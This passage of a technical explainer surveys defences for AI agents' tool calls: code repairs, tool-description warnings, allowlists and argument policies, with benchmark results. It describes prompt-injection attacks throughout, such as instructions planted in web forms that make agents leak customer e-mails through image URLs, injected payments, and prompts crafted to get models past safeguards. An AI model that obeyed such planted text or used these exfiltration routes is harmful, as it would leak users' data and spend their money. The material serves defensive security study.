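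Neither count measures how common such flaws are. The 45 vulnerable servers can't be read as 45% of the 100 popular projects, because the database records could concern any open-source server, including ones outside the 100. To estimate prevalence, researchers would have to examine a random sample of servers, each with the same care. Which flaws get published depends on where security researchers looked, which problems they could recognise and whether the maintainers disclosed them, so a server with no reports may be safe or may never have been examined.

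The counts are also weak evidence of trends. He et al. found that 20 of their 24 records gave only a year of disclosure, and their software assigned those records to January, which produced an artificial peak in January 2025. The number of flaws also does not indicate how many attackers used them.

Shi and colleagues also report that 40 of their 53 flaws take effect when an application invokes a tool, rather than when it registers one. They see this as evidence that model-generated arguments play a central role. The count shows that the values in a call are the main route to these flaws, but not that a model supplied the harmful value in any given case. Attackers can exploit server bugs directly, as He and colleagues point out, without a language model.

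### Repairing the tool

The most dependable fixes keep data separate from instructions, so that the second program doesn't interpret the value as a command. For a database, the developer uses a parameterised query, the defence against SQL injection mentioned earlier, which has placeholders where the values go. The database then treats the apostrophe in Mrs O'Brien's name as part of the name. This method works for values but generally not for names of tables or columns, which a tool should choose from a fixed list. It can't help when a tool's only argument is a complete query, because everything the model supplies is already part of the command.

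MITRE recommends using a library call instead of an external program wherever possible. A tool that lists files, for example, can use the programming language's own function and never start a shell. If the developer needs an external program, the tool should pass it a list of separate arguments instead of a single string for a shell to split. A semicolon in a value then has no special effect, but the program may still read the whole value as an option. MITRE warns about this problem, argument injection, in its advice on quoting.

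Many programs accept a marker after which they treat everything as data, and MITRE suggests using one in the file-listing example. This would not have worked directly for mcp-server-git, because Git uses the usual marker to separate references from file names and would treat a branch name placed after it as a file name. This is a good reason for a tool-specific check like the one Anthropic added. General advice can eliminate most of the problem, but someone still has to know how each program reads its input.

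Where the tool can't separate data from instructions, it has to validate the value or escape its special characters (mark them as ordinary text). MITRE advises developers to accept only known-good values rather than rely on a list of bad ones. It also advises decoding a value and converting it to a standard form before checking it, since converting it later can undo the check. Deleting special characters is a poor fix for free text. A customer may well write "lamp broken; box crushed", and removing the semicolon changes the record.

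Unlike many restrictions on agents, these repairs seldom prevent legitimate work. In the terms used earlier, they remove cases from *R* and take almost nothing from *G* ∩ *A*, because a customer complaining about a lamp doesn't need the shop's database to run the complaint as a command. The repairs don't stop the model from picking the wrong order or issuing a refund the customer didn't want.

In practice, repairs are slower and larger than the advice suggests. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 37 days after disclosure to repair the flaws they fixed, and that the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Repairs changed an average of 204 lines in three or four files, although a few large rewrites could have raised that average. Of the 41 repairs they examined, 19 replaced the implementation with a safer one, 17 cleaned the input, and five removed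 or isolated the feature. Four of the 41 tools were still exploitable afterwards.

### Warning the model instead

These delays are the main argument for another approach from the same team, which is to change the tool description that the model reads. A company that uses somebody else's server may be able to do this even if it can't change the server's code. Shi and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,856 tools on their 100 popular servers and found that 65% explained only the tool's basic function. Only 7% of the tool descriptions and fewer than 2% of the parameter descriptions contained any security guidance. Markdownify's web-page tool, for example, was described as "Convert a webpage to markdown", with no mention of internal addresses.

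The SpellSmith system uses a tool's name, description and schema to infer which sensitive operation the tool can perform, which arguments might carry untrusted text and which class of flaw might result. It adds these inferences to the tool's description, along with instructions about what to refuse. Before a call runs, SpellSmith prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments look dangerous. It does not change the server's code.

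To test this, the team wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the known flaws, using ten existing strategies for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All the tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

| Warning in the description | Without the self-check | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| A general warning about this family of flaws | 28.41% | 1.52% |
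| A warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| The warning SpellSmith wrote | 9.09% | 0.13% |

In the best result, only one prompt out of 792 succeeded (0.13%). Most of the reduction comes from the self-check, which alone cuts the successes from 506 to 25. Surprisingly, a specific warning about the wrong flaw works better than a correct but general one, and nearly as well as SpellSmith's own. The warning may work mainly by making the model more suspicious of the tool, rather than by helping it recognise a particular flaw.

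A more suspicious model may also refuse legitimate calls, and Shi and colleagues give no figure for this. An agent that refused every call would be useless, yet it would score 0%, which is better than SpellSmith. Without a measure of utility, the experiment can't show whether SpellSmith separates harmful calls from harmless ones or mostly discourages the model from using the tool.

SpellSmith relies on the model to apply the safeguard. Its warning is text in the model's input, a soft constraint of the kind Saboo and Dong advise against relying on, and its self-check asks the model to judge its own call. An attacker who found the one prompt that worked could use it again. The warning also doesn't stop someone who sends a request to the server without going through the model, whereas Anthropic's fix refuses any value with a leading hyphen, whoever sends it.

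Shi and colleagues claim that SpellSmith is comparable in effectiveness to code repairs at lower cost, but their figures don't support a direct comparison. The result for code repairs is a share of tools (four of 41 remained exploitable), while the result for SpellSmith is a share of attempts (one of 792 prompts succeeded). Every vulnerable tool behind SpellSmith's warnings remained exploitable by anyone who could get the right value through to it. SpellSmith makes most sense as a temporary measure until a server is repaired, provided the company first tests how many ordinary requests the model starts to refuse.

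## Allowlists of commands, paths and destinations

A tool that treats every value as data can still open the wrong file or send a report to the wrong person. Many developers therefore add an allowlist, a list of permitted values, and refuse everything else. An allowlist works only if each entry permits exactly what its author intended.

### The membership test

The check converts a value *v* to a standard form *N*(*v*) and accepts the call if *N*(*v*) matches an entry on the list. The developer has to choose the entries, the matching rule, and the standard form.

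An allowlist can contain tools, commands, folders, web domains or recipients. Tools are the coarsest choice, because allowing `issue_refund` allows every refund it can make. In one experiment, a list of permitted tools stopped none of 200 attacks on tool arguments.

An exact match permits only what the author wrote down. A pattern permits more, and a small difference in spelling can change what it permits. In Claude Code's permission rules, as Anthropic documents them, an asterisk matches any text, including spaces. The rule `git log *` permits only Git's log command, while `git *` permits every Git command. The rule `ls *` permits the file-listing program, but `ls*`, without the space, also permits `lsof`, a different program. A rule such as `git * main` may look limited to a branch called main, but the asterisk can also match an option that makes Git run another program. Claude Code warns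 about such rules when it starts.

Even a plain domain name can mean different things within one company's products. Anthropic's *Server tools* covers the domain lists for its web search and web fetch tools, and the *Claude Platform release notes* describe the host list in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The company also has a list for links that open immediately.

| List | What the entry `example.com` permits |
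|---|---|
| Domains for web search and web fetch | That domain and all its subdomains |
| `allowed_hosts` in Managed Agents | That exact host only (subdomains need an entry starting with `*.`) |
| Links that open immediately | Nothing, because a web entry must begin with `https://` |

A developer who copies an entry from one list to another can therefore permit far more sites than before, or none. Managed Agents catches one such mismatch. If a web tool's list contains a host that the environment's list doesn't cover, the session fails to start and the developer gets an error.

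A missed match is safer on an allowlist than on a blocklist. If Claude Code fails to recognise a permitted command, it asks the user, which causes a short delay, but if it fails to recognise a banned command, the command may run. Anthropic cautions that a rule against a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The company has deliberately made deny rules match more broadly than allow rules. For example, when a command begins by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few known to be safe.

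### Comparing the form the tool will use

Suppose the shop's agent may open customers' photographs in the folder `/returns`. Code that checks only whether a path begins with `/returns` also accepts `/returns-2019`, a different folder. It also accepts paths that start in `/returns` and then use `..` to move to its parent folder. Paths that pass through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, are accepted too. In each case, the operating system opens a file outside `/returns`.

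The code should first resolve the path to its actual location, then check that this location is inside the permitted folder. It should open the resolved location rather than resolve the original text again, because a link can change after the check. If *T*(*v*) is what the tool will reach, the check is sound only when a match for *N*(*v*) guarantees that *T*(*v*) is permitted. The easiest way to ensure this is to compute both with the same code. He et al. draw a similar lesson for file paths in MCP servers.

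Web addresses have even more equivalent spellings. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), Claude Code's fetching tool enforces a length limit, upgrades the connection to HTTPS and strips out any credentials before checking with Anthropic's server that the domain is allowed. If the check came first, the server would approve one address and the tool would fetch another.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned about domain names that use look-alike letters from other alphabets. An exact comparison rejects a look-alike of a permitted domain because it is a different domain. The look-alike can still get through if an administrator pastes it into the list, or if the checker and the web client convert such letters differently. Anthropic recommended plain ASCII names and regular audits.

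Shell commands are even harder to restrict because the shell rewrites them before running them. Anthropic calls rules that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to restrict `curl`, a download program, to GitHub. The rule fails to match if the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Anthropic suggests denying such programs and giving the agent the fetching tool with a domain rule instead. When the restriction must hold, it suggests adding a sandbox that limits network access.

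### A list of safe commands that was too broad

Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it runs without asking the user. Before version 1.0.4, according to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), this list was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. The flaw, CVE-2025-55284, was in the list itself, unlike the command-parsing errors that Anthropic fixed later in version 1.0.93.

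As with that later flaw, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's input. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) lists scores of 7.1 on CVSS 4.0 and 7.5 on version 3.x, both high. Anthropic had forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update before the flaw was published, so it affected no current users.

It is hard to tell from a command's name alone whether it is safe. A program that never changes a file can still send data to a server. Anthropic's current allowlist includes familiar programs for reading and searching files, plus read-only forms of Git, but it has many exceptions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before running `find`, a file-search program, with an action that deletes what it finds. It also asks before running `ps`, which lists running programs, if an argument could make it print environment variables, and before a Windows command opens a network path, which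 can send the user's credentials to another machine.

Anthropic added one of the checks on `ps` only in version 2.1.290, so it is still refining the list. Claude Code also asks for approval whenever it can't fully parse a command. This is a sensible default for syntax the exceptions don't cover, but it doesn't catch a command that parses correctly and has an effect they missed.

Some allowlist entries permit commands whose effects depend on files the agent can edit. Anthropic gives `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, as an example of a command that users can approve permanently. The project's files determine what those tests do, and a coding agent often has permission to edit them, which lets it change the command's effect without changing its text. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, permission rules don't constrain a shell command once it is running.

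### A repository limit missing from later calls

A developer can restrict mcp-server-git, the Git server discussed earlier, to one repository at startup. Each tool call has a `repo_path` argument that selects the repository to work on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that versions before 2025.12.17 didn't check whether this path was inside the configured repository. A call could therefore operate on any other repository that the server's process could reach, despite the restriction.

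The fix resolves both the configured path and the requested one, including any symbolic links, and checks that the requested path is inside the repository before Git runs. If it resolved only the requested path, it would wrongly refuse valid requests when the configured path went through a link.

INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity, while He and colleagues call it critical and attribute it to incomplete path normalisation. The official description instead identifies a missing check. This difference matters when looking for the same flaw in another server, because normalising a path doesn't restrict access unless the code then compares the path with the limit. CISA had found no exploitation as of 18 December 2025 and rated the technical impact as partial, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025).

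With the check missing, only the account's permissions limited what the server could read. If the account had been able to read only the intended repository, the server would have exposed nothing else.

### Destinations that change owner or serve everyone

An allowlist entry can be correct when written and become dangerous later without any change to the list. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, had this problem in 2025. The security company Noma found that an attacker could put instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and an Agentforce agent would later process them (The Hacker News, 2025).

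The agent could then place customers' e-mail addresses in the URL of an image. Loading the image would send the data to the server in that URL. Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material, should have blocked unknown servers. But Noma said in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben that one domain on the list "had expired and become available for purchase". Anyone who bought the domain could have used it to receive the data, because the policy allowed it.

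Better matching would not have helped, because the domain in the address was exactly the one on the list, and a domain can change owners without changing its name. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed new controls on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September.

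Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed or risk disruption. This blocks unlisted destinations, but each customer has to maintain a list, and the domains on it can expire too. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also announced, in an entry dated 25 August, that agents would need human confirmation for several actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password.

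A domain can also serve many unrelated people. Dataconomy (2025) relays Salesforce's advice to list the external services an agent uses, with forms.google.com as an example. The sample entry in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* is docs.google.com. Both hosts serve documents or forms from many accounts, so allowing either one allows an attacker's content as well as the company's own.

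An entry for the full path of one form would be narrower, but not every allowlist supports paths. Anthropic's web fetch tool compares only the domain, and an entry that includes a path never matches. If a list also matches subdomains automatically, one entry can allow many customers' sites, since some hosting services give each customer a subdomain of the same parent.

Redirects are easier to control. Since 20 October 2026, Managed Agents has checked every address a redirect leads to against both the organisation's domain list and the tool's own list. This prevents a permitted site from forwarding the agent to an unlisted one, but it doesn't help when the attacker has an account on the permitted site.

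OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security later found more leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which both companies have since patched. An allowlist of web destinations controls only one route by which data can leave, so an agent that can also send e-mail needs a separate limit on recipients.

### Addresses that have appeared before

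To leak a secret through a web address, an agent usually has to write a new address with the secret in it. Developers can block this by allowing only exact addresses that already exist in a source the model didn't write. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide which sites are trustworthy.

Anthropic's web fetch tool checks where an address appeared in the conversation. According to the current Chinese edition of its documentation, *網頁擷取工具*, the tool accepts addresses from user messages, earlier web searches and fetches, and the results of tools run by the developer's application. It refuses addresses that appear only in Claude's own output or in the system prompt. It also refuses an address that seems to contain a password or key, unless that credential was in the system prompt or the text of a user message.

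Tool results weaken the rule because a tool can repeat text the model wrote. If the model writes an address into a command that prints its input, or into a call whose error message quotes it, the address comes back in a tool result and by default counts as having appeared before. Developers can use the `url_sources` setting to exclude results from particular tools, or all tool results. Managed Agents is stricter. Since 7 October 2026, it has ignored addresses that appear only in the output of the shell, the file reader or an MCP tool.

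User messages are a weak point too. Many applications paste untrusted text into them (Willison, 2025), so the tool would treat an address in a forwarded e-mail as one the user supplied.

Anthropic acknowledged in earlier documentation that "there is still residual risk" under this rule. One reason is that the choice of address can reveal information. If a planted page has eight links, choosing one conveys at most three bits, so five such choices convey at most 15. That could encode a four-digit PIN but not a customer list. The tool's `max_uses` setting can limit fetches per turn, but there is no default limit.

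OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records public web addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen that exact address. Otherwise, it looks for another site or shows the user a warning. An address with a customer's data newly added to it should fail this test even on a permitted host, which helps with the shared-domain problem.

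The safeguard, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also catches legitimate links that the crawler hasn't seen. Users must confirm every link to a site that has opted out of being catalogued. The approval request shows the information that the address would transmit, which gives the user something specific to judge, but OpenAI warns that frequent warnings can train people to click through them.

OpenAI guarantees protection only against unnoticed data leaks through the address itself. A public page can still contain false information or new instructions for the agent, and an address that passes either company's test may lead to the wrong page for the task.

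### When an allowlist is enough

Allowlists work best when the legitimate values are few, rarely change, and are harmless in every use the tool permits. The shop's refund tool nearly meets these conditions if it needs to contact only one payment service. A list containing only that service's host blocks every other destination without blocking legitimate refunds. Someone still has to confirm now and then that the service owns the host, and the refund itself needs separate checks.

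Allowlists are a poor fit for order numbers because new ones appear every day and each belongs to a particular customer. They are also a poor fit for the websites a research agent visits, since nobody can list every useful source beforehand.

A short, stable list can still permit harmful calls. Suppose another agent e-mails weekly return totals to three managers. Allowing only their addresses keeps the report inside the company but still lets the agent send them a customer's medical note. The developer has to consider the worst message the agent could send to each address, as well as the intended report.

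## Rules on argument values and who writes them

Whether a refund is acceptable depends on who is asking and what they paid. Unlike an allowlist, an argument rule can take this into account, because the condition it places on a tool can use facts the surrounding software already holds as well as the values in the call. A set of these rules is called a policy.

### One rule and two calls

A rule for the shop could allow `issue_refund` if the order belongs to the logged-in customer and `amount` is no more than the price paid.

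Suppose customer 88 has logged in and paid $149 for a lamp on order 471047. The model calls the tool with that order number, an amount of 149 and the note "arrived broken". The rule's code takes the customer's identity from the login session and looks up the order. The owner is customer 88 and the amount equals the price, so the tool runs. Later the model copies a neighbour's order number, 520316, from a forwarded e-mail and calls the tool with an amount of 60. The database lists customer 12 as the owner, so the application returns an error and pays nothing.

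If the model repeated the first call, the rule would allow it again, and the shop would refund $298 for a $149 lamp. The rule compares the amount with the price without subtracting earlier refunds. The rule's author could easily miss this because its wording sounds complete.

The phrasing also determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Allow if the amount is at most the price" stops the refund when the database doesn't respond, because the code can't confirm the condition. "Refuse if the amount exceeds the price" lets the refund through, because the code can't confirm that the amount is too high. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) treat these as two types of rule in *NOMOS*, and their software favours the first for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

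### Rules that people write

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. Its gateway sits between the agents and their tools and can check each call against rules in Cedar, a language for access control. A person writes these rules, which specify who may call which tool, through which gateway and under what conditions. In a refund example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user named John may issue refunds, and only for $500 or less. However, the example's rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is on the safe side, and John would probably report the refusal.

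According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, every AgentCore rule must validate against a schema that the service generates from the tools' own definitions, so a rule about an argument that doesn't exist should fail before it takes effect. The conditions of an ordinary Cedar rule can use only the caller's identity and the call's own input. The shop can therefore cap refunds at $500 but can't require that the order belong to the customer, because the owner's name is in the database. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes an extension that can compare an argument with an earlier tool result. Without that extension, the ownership check has to go in the tool's code.

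According to AWS, one advantage of these rules is that people can audit them separately from the code. A manager who can't read the refund tool's code can probably understand a one-line refund cap. But someone has to think of each rule, and a company with fifty pages of procedures has a lot to translate into rules.

### Compiling a written policy

NOMOS automates that translation. It takes the policy document, the tools' schemas and a vocabulary of conditions that a person has prepared (34 conditions for three customer-service domains), and produces a short list of rules. Each rule specifies the tools it covers, one condition from the vocabulary and the policy sentence it enforces. A language model reads the clauses and proposes rules in five separate passes, and software keeps those that appear in a majority of passes. Code then enforces the rules without a model, checking each call in microseconds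 using facts from tool results and the user's own messages but never the agent's claims.

The compiler tests whether each rule can work before it takes effect. The model turned a clause about authenticating the user at the start of a conversation into a proposed rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no user could have authenticated. Other proposals required the user's approval to look up a flight's status, or tested an argument the tool didn't have. Yu and colleagues found structural defects of this kind in 29 of 79 proposals for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. After repairs, voting and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When they turned off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules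 could not work.

A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. One telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. To catch such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded conversations of an agent that ran without them. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

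They then tested the airline and retail rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, compiled rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, compiled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
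| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, though the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row. The violation rates depend partly on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer covers several announced changes, the rates without rules drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The compiled rules still reduce both rates, but by less.

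### A new policy for every task

A company's policy applies to every request. A personal assistant needs a narrower policy, because sending money is right when the user asks it to repay a friend but wrong when the user asks for an inbox summary. Progent and Sapien therefore have a language model write a policy for each task.

Their developers tested both on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It simulates an assistant in four settings: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, travel booking, and an office workspace with e-mail, calendars and files. Combining its 97 user tasks with attackers' goals gives 949 pairs. In each pair, the attacker's instructions are in something the agent may read, such as a bill or a hotel review. Researchers measure the attack success rate, and they measure utility with and without an attack.

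Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the model the user's request and the list of tools. It returns rules that allow or forbid calls according to their arguments. A call runs only if it matches an allow rule and no forbid rule. The agent learns new facts as it works, so the model can also propose a new policy after a tool result, which an attacker may have written. Progent handles this risk by comparing the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a logic solver tests whether

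*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *P*′ is the proposed replacement. If so, the new policy only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If *P*′ allows even one additional call, the update needs approval. Lowering a refund limit from $149 to $60 would go through, but adding a second order would not.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore came mostly from GPT-4o writing good policies for these tasks, and not at all from the solver's guarantee. Its initial policies, written before the agent had read anything, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates.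 When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload is manageable.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver makes any loosening visible, but the approver still has to recognise when it's harmful. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken approval or an ambiguous request can leave the agent with more permission than it needs.

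A policy written from a user's request cannot require a specific value for an argument if the request leaves that value out. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their Gemma model, 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of these came from two tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill but doesn't name the account.

The NOMOS rules allow payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. By AgentDojo's count they stopped all 288 attacks, but in 8 runs the agent still sent the injected payment to somebody the user had paid before. Those runs don't count as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker. AgentDojo has no company policy to compile, so Yu and colleagues wrote one. In the other three settings, rules of this kind lowered utility by as much as 76 points, largely because ordinary tasks there involve people and items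 the agent finds by reading.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. The model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. But if the user hands the decision to a document, as in "do the tasks on my list", the model writes the rest of the policy after the agent fetches that document. The policy is a pattern of permitted calls with conditions in Python, some of which refer to earlier results. The model then reviews its draft against a checklist, but no solver or proof confirms that the policy matches the request.

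Tiffany and colleagues used a harsher test than usual. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. With four recent Gemini and Claude models, the policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks. A simple list of permitted tools still ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%, because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that misuse the tools each task requires. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's, because Progent's agent was free to ignore the attacker.

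More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write, which exact conditions can't check. Loose policies accounted for another 16% on Toolathlon, often because the policy specified the folder but not the file. In one AgentDojo case, the model misnamed an argument in its condition and left the real one unrestricted. Checking the condition against the tool's schema, as both AgentCore and NOMOS do, would have caught this.

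Under the stricter policies, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". Writing a policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, which is a long wait for a short task.

### Proving that the policy's code is correct

VeriGuard, from Google researchers, turns a security request into ordinary Python. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with the request in plain language and a description of the agent. A model writes a function that allows or denies an action, along with formal constraints the function has to meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses a plausible reading if nobody is available. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove the statement

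{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}.

This means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold afterwards. Nagini could prove that a refund function never allows an amount above the price, whatever the two numbers are, while tests can only check some combinations.

The proof can't establish that a price cap is the right rule. Miculicich and colleagues say users have to check the constraints themselves, because a model wrote those too. At run time, a model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. If it reads the price of a $60 order as $149, the function will correctly apply its rule to the wrong number and allow a $149 refund.

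VeriGuard reduced average attack success on ASB from between 50% and 64%, depending on the model, to zero. A simpler guard that only used a model to check whether each action broke the policy also reached zero, but the agent completed more of its tasks with VeriGuard, for example 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step, so this experiment can't measure how much security the proof adds. On two access-control benchmarks, VeriGuard made the right decision every time for hospital records and 95% to 97% of the time for web tasks.

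### CapLite and the comparison of defences

Progent, Sapien and VeriGuard depend on a model to write something that code then enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) asked whether small models that people run on their own machines can do this reliably, and built a defence that doesn't need them to.

CapLite derives its rules from the tools' definitions. It looks up the first verb of each tool's name and description in fixed word lists. Verbs such as "get" and "search" indicate a tool that only reads, while "send" and "pay" indicate one that changes something, which Xu and colleagues call a write. If the verbs are on neither list, CapLite refuses to use the tool. Every argument of a write counts as authority-bearing unless its name, description or type marks it as free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options. In the refund tool, `order_id` and `amount` would be authority-bearing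 and `note` would be free text. But "issue" and "refund" aren't on the lists, so the developer would have to begin the tool's description with a listed verb such as "pay".

A planning step receives only the user's request and the tools' definitions. It lists up to ten calls, with placeholders for values that aren't available yet. No later step can add, remove or reorder the write calls on this list. The model then makes whatever read calls it needs. It must fill each placeholder with a value that code has extracted from the results. For an authority-bearing argument, the code offers only extracted values that also appear in the user's request. The model writes free text, such as the body of an e-mail, without these restrictions.

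CapLite uses ordinary code to make the final check before each write. Every authority-bearing value must exactly match something in the request, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't permit an amount of 1. If a value has no match, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

Suppose a customer writes, "Refund $149 for order 471047, the lamp arrived broken", and attaches a document with a planted instruction to refund order 520316. The plan already contains its one refund before the model opens the document. The model can't add a second refund afterwards, and the final check would reject 520316 anyway because the customer never mentioned it.

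Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four other defences on AgentDojo. These were Progent; IPIGuard, in which the model plans a graph of tool calls in advance; DRIFT, which checks calls against a planned sequence and a list of constraints; and CaMeL, which runs a program the model writes and tracks where each value came from. They used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. The same model served as the agent and wrote whatever the defence required. In 20 of the 949 pairs, the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the agent's answer. None of the tool rules can prevent that, so they counted successful attacks on the other 929 pairs, which gives 15 × 929 = 13,935 attacked runs for each defence.

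| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 50.2% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CapLite's result of zero successful attacks follows from its design, provided the code is correct and classifies the tools properly. Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that names the tools to call and two aimed at CapLite itself, and none succeeded.

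They then tested eight of the models with parts of the system removed. Without the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, though the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more of their tasks when there was no attack. When the check was kept but the agents could add new writes to the plan after reading, 53 attacks succeeded. An attacker can sometimes build a harmful call entirely from values the user mentioned, so checking the values isn't enough unless the list of writes is also fixed.

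Under attack, CapLite's task completion rate was 21 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agents. Of its 1,046 failures without an attack, 43% came from a plan with wrong or missing writes. In another 38%, the plan ran without being stopped, but the result was still wrong. Stronger models might avoid many of these failures, although a fixed plan can't repeat a step for each item in a list the agent has yet to read. Only 8% came mainly from requests for confirmation, which the test always left unanswered. A real user could answer these requests but would be interrupted by them.

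The guarantee doesn't cover dates, times or free text, so an injection can still, for example, alter the body of a message to the right person. An exact match shows only that a value appears somewhere in the request. If a customer writes, "I paid $149 for order 471047 and would like $20 back for the scratch", a refund of $149 passes. All the results come from AgentDojo's four settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much work CapLite would leave undone elsewhere.

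### Failing open and failing closed

Xu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that, generally, a model's mistakes tend to let attacks through (failing open) when it writes down what is allowed, and tend to stop the work (failing closed) when it writes the program that runs.

If a policy should allow messages only to Alice but the model writes a rule that allows messages to anyone, the enforcing code can't detect the mistake and permits the extra calls. The message to Alice still goes out, so the user sees nothing wrong. A mistake in a program is usually easier to notice. If the model leaves out a bracket or calls a function that doesn't exist, the program doesn't run, so the attack doesn't either. On 8 of the 15 models, CaMeL failed to produce a working program in more than 15% of runs, and on one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, it failed in 68%.

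Policies can also be too strict. Model-written policies for Progent blocked between 25% and 77% of the writes that agents attempted under attack, and they reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. A policy that is too strict in some places can still fail open in others, and failing open is the kind of mistake that matters for security.

CaMeL's use of programs probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Progent's 676 successful attacks and CaMeL's 20. A program that runs can still do the wrong thing, so CaMeL's human developers also wrote rules about where data may go in each AgentDojo setting. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of those rules from the effect of using programs.

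Larger models didn't solve the problem within the range that Xu and colleagues tested. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and the policies they wrote didn't make up for it. With Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more attacks succeeded with Progent (38) than without it (33). These results are a reason not to let a small local model write its own permissions, but they aren't good evidence against using a frontier model to write them, because the results for GPT-4o and for Sapien's newer models are much better.

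### Who notices a missing rule

People complain about a rule that refuses too much. A missing rule produces no complaint, because the call succeeds and the record looks normal.

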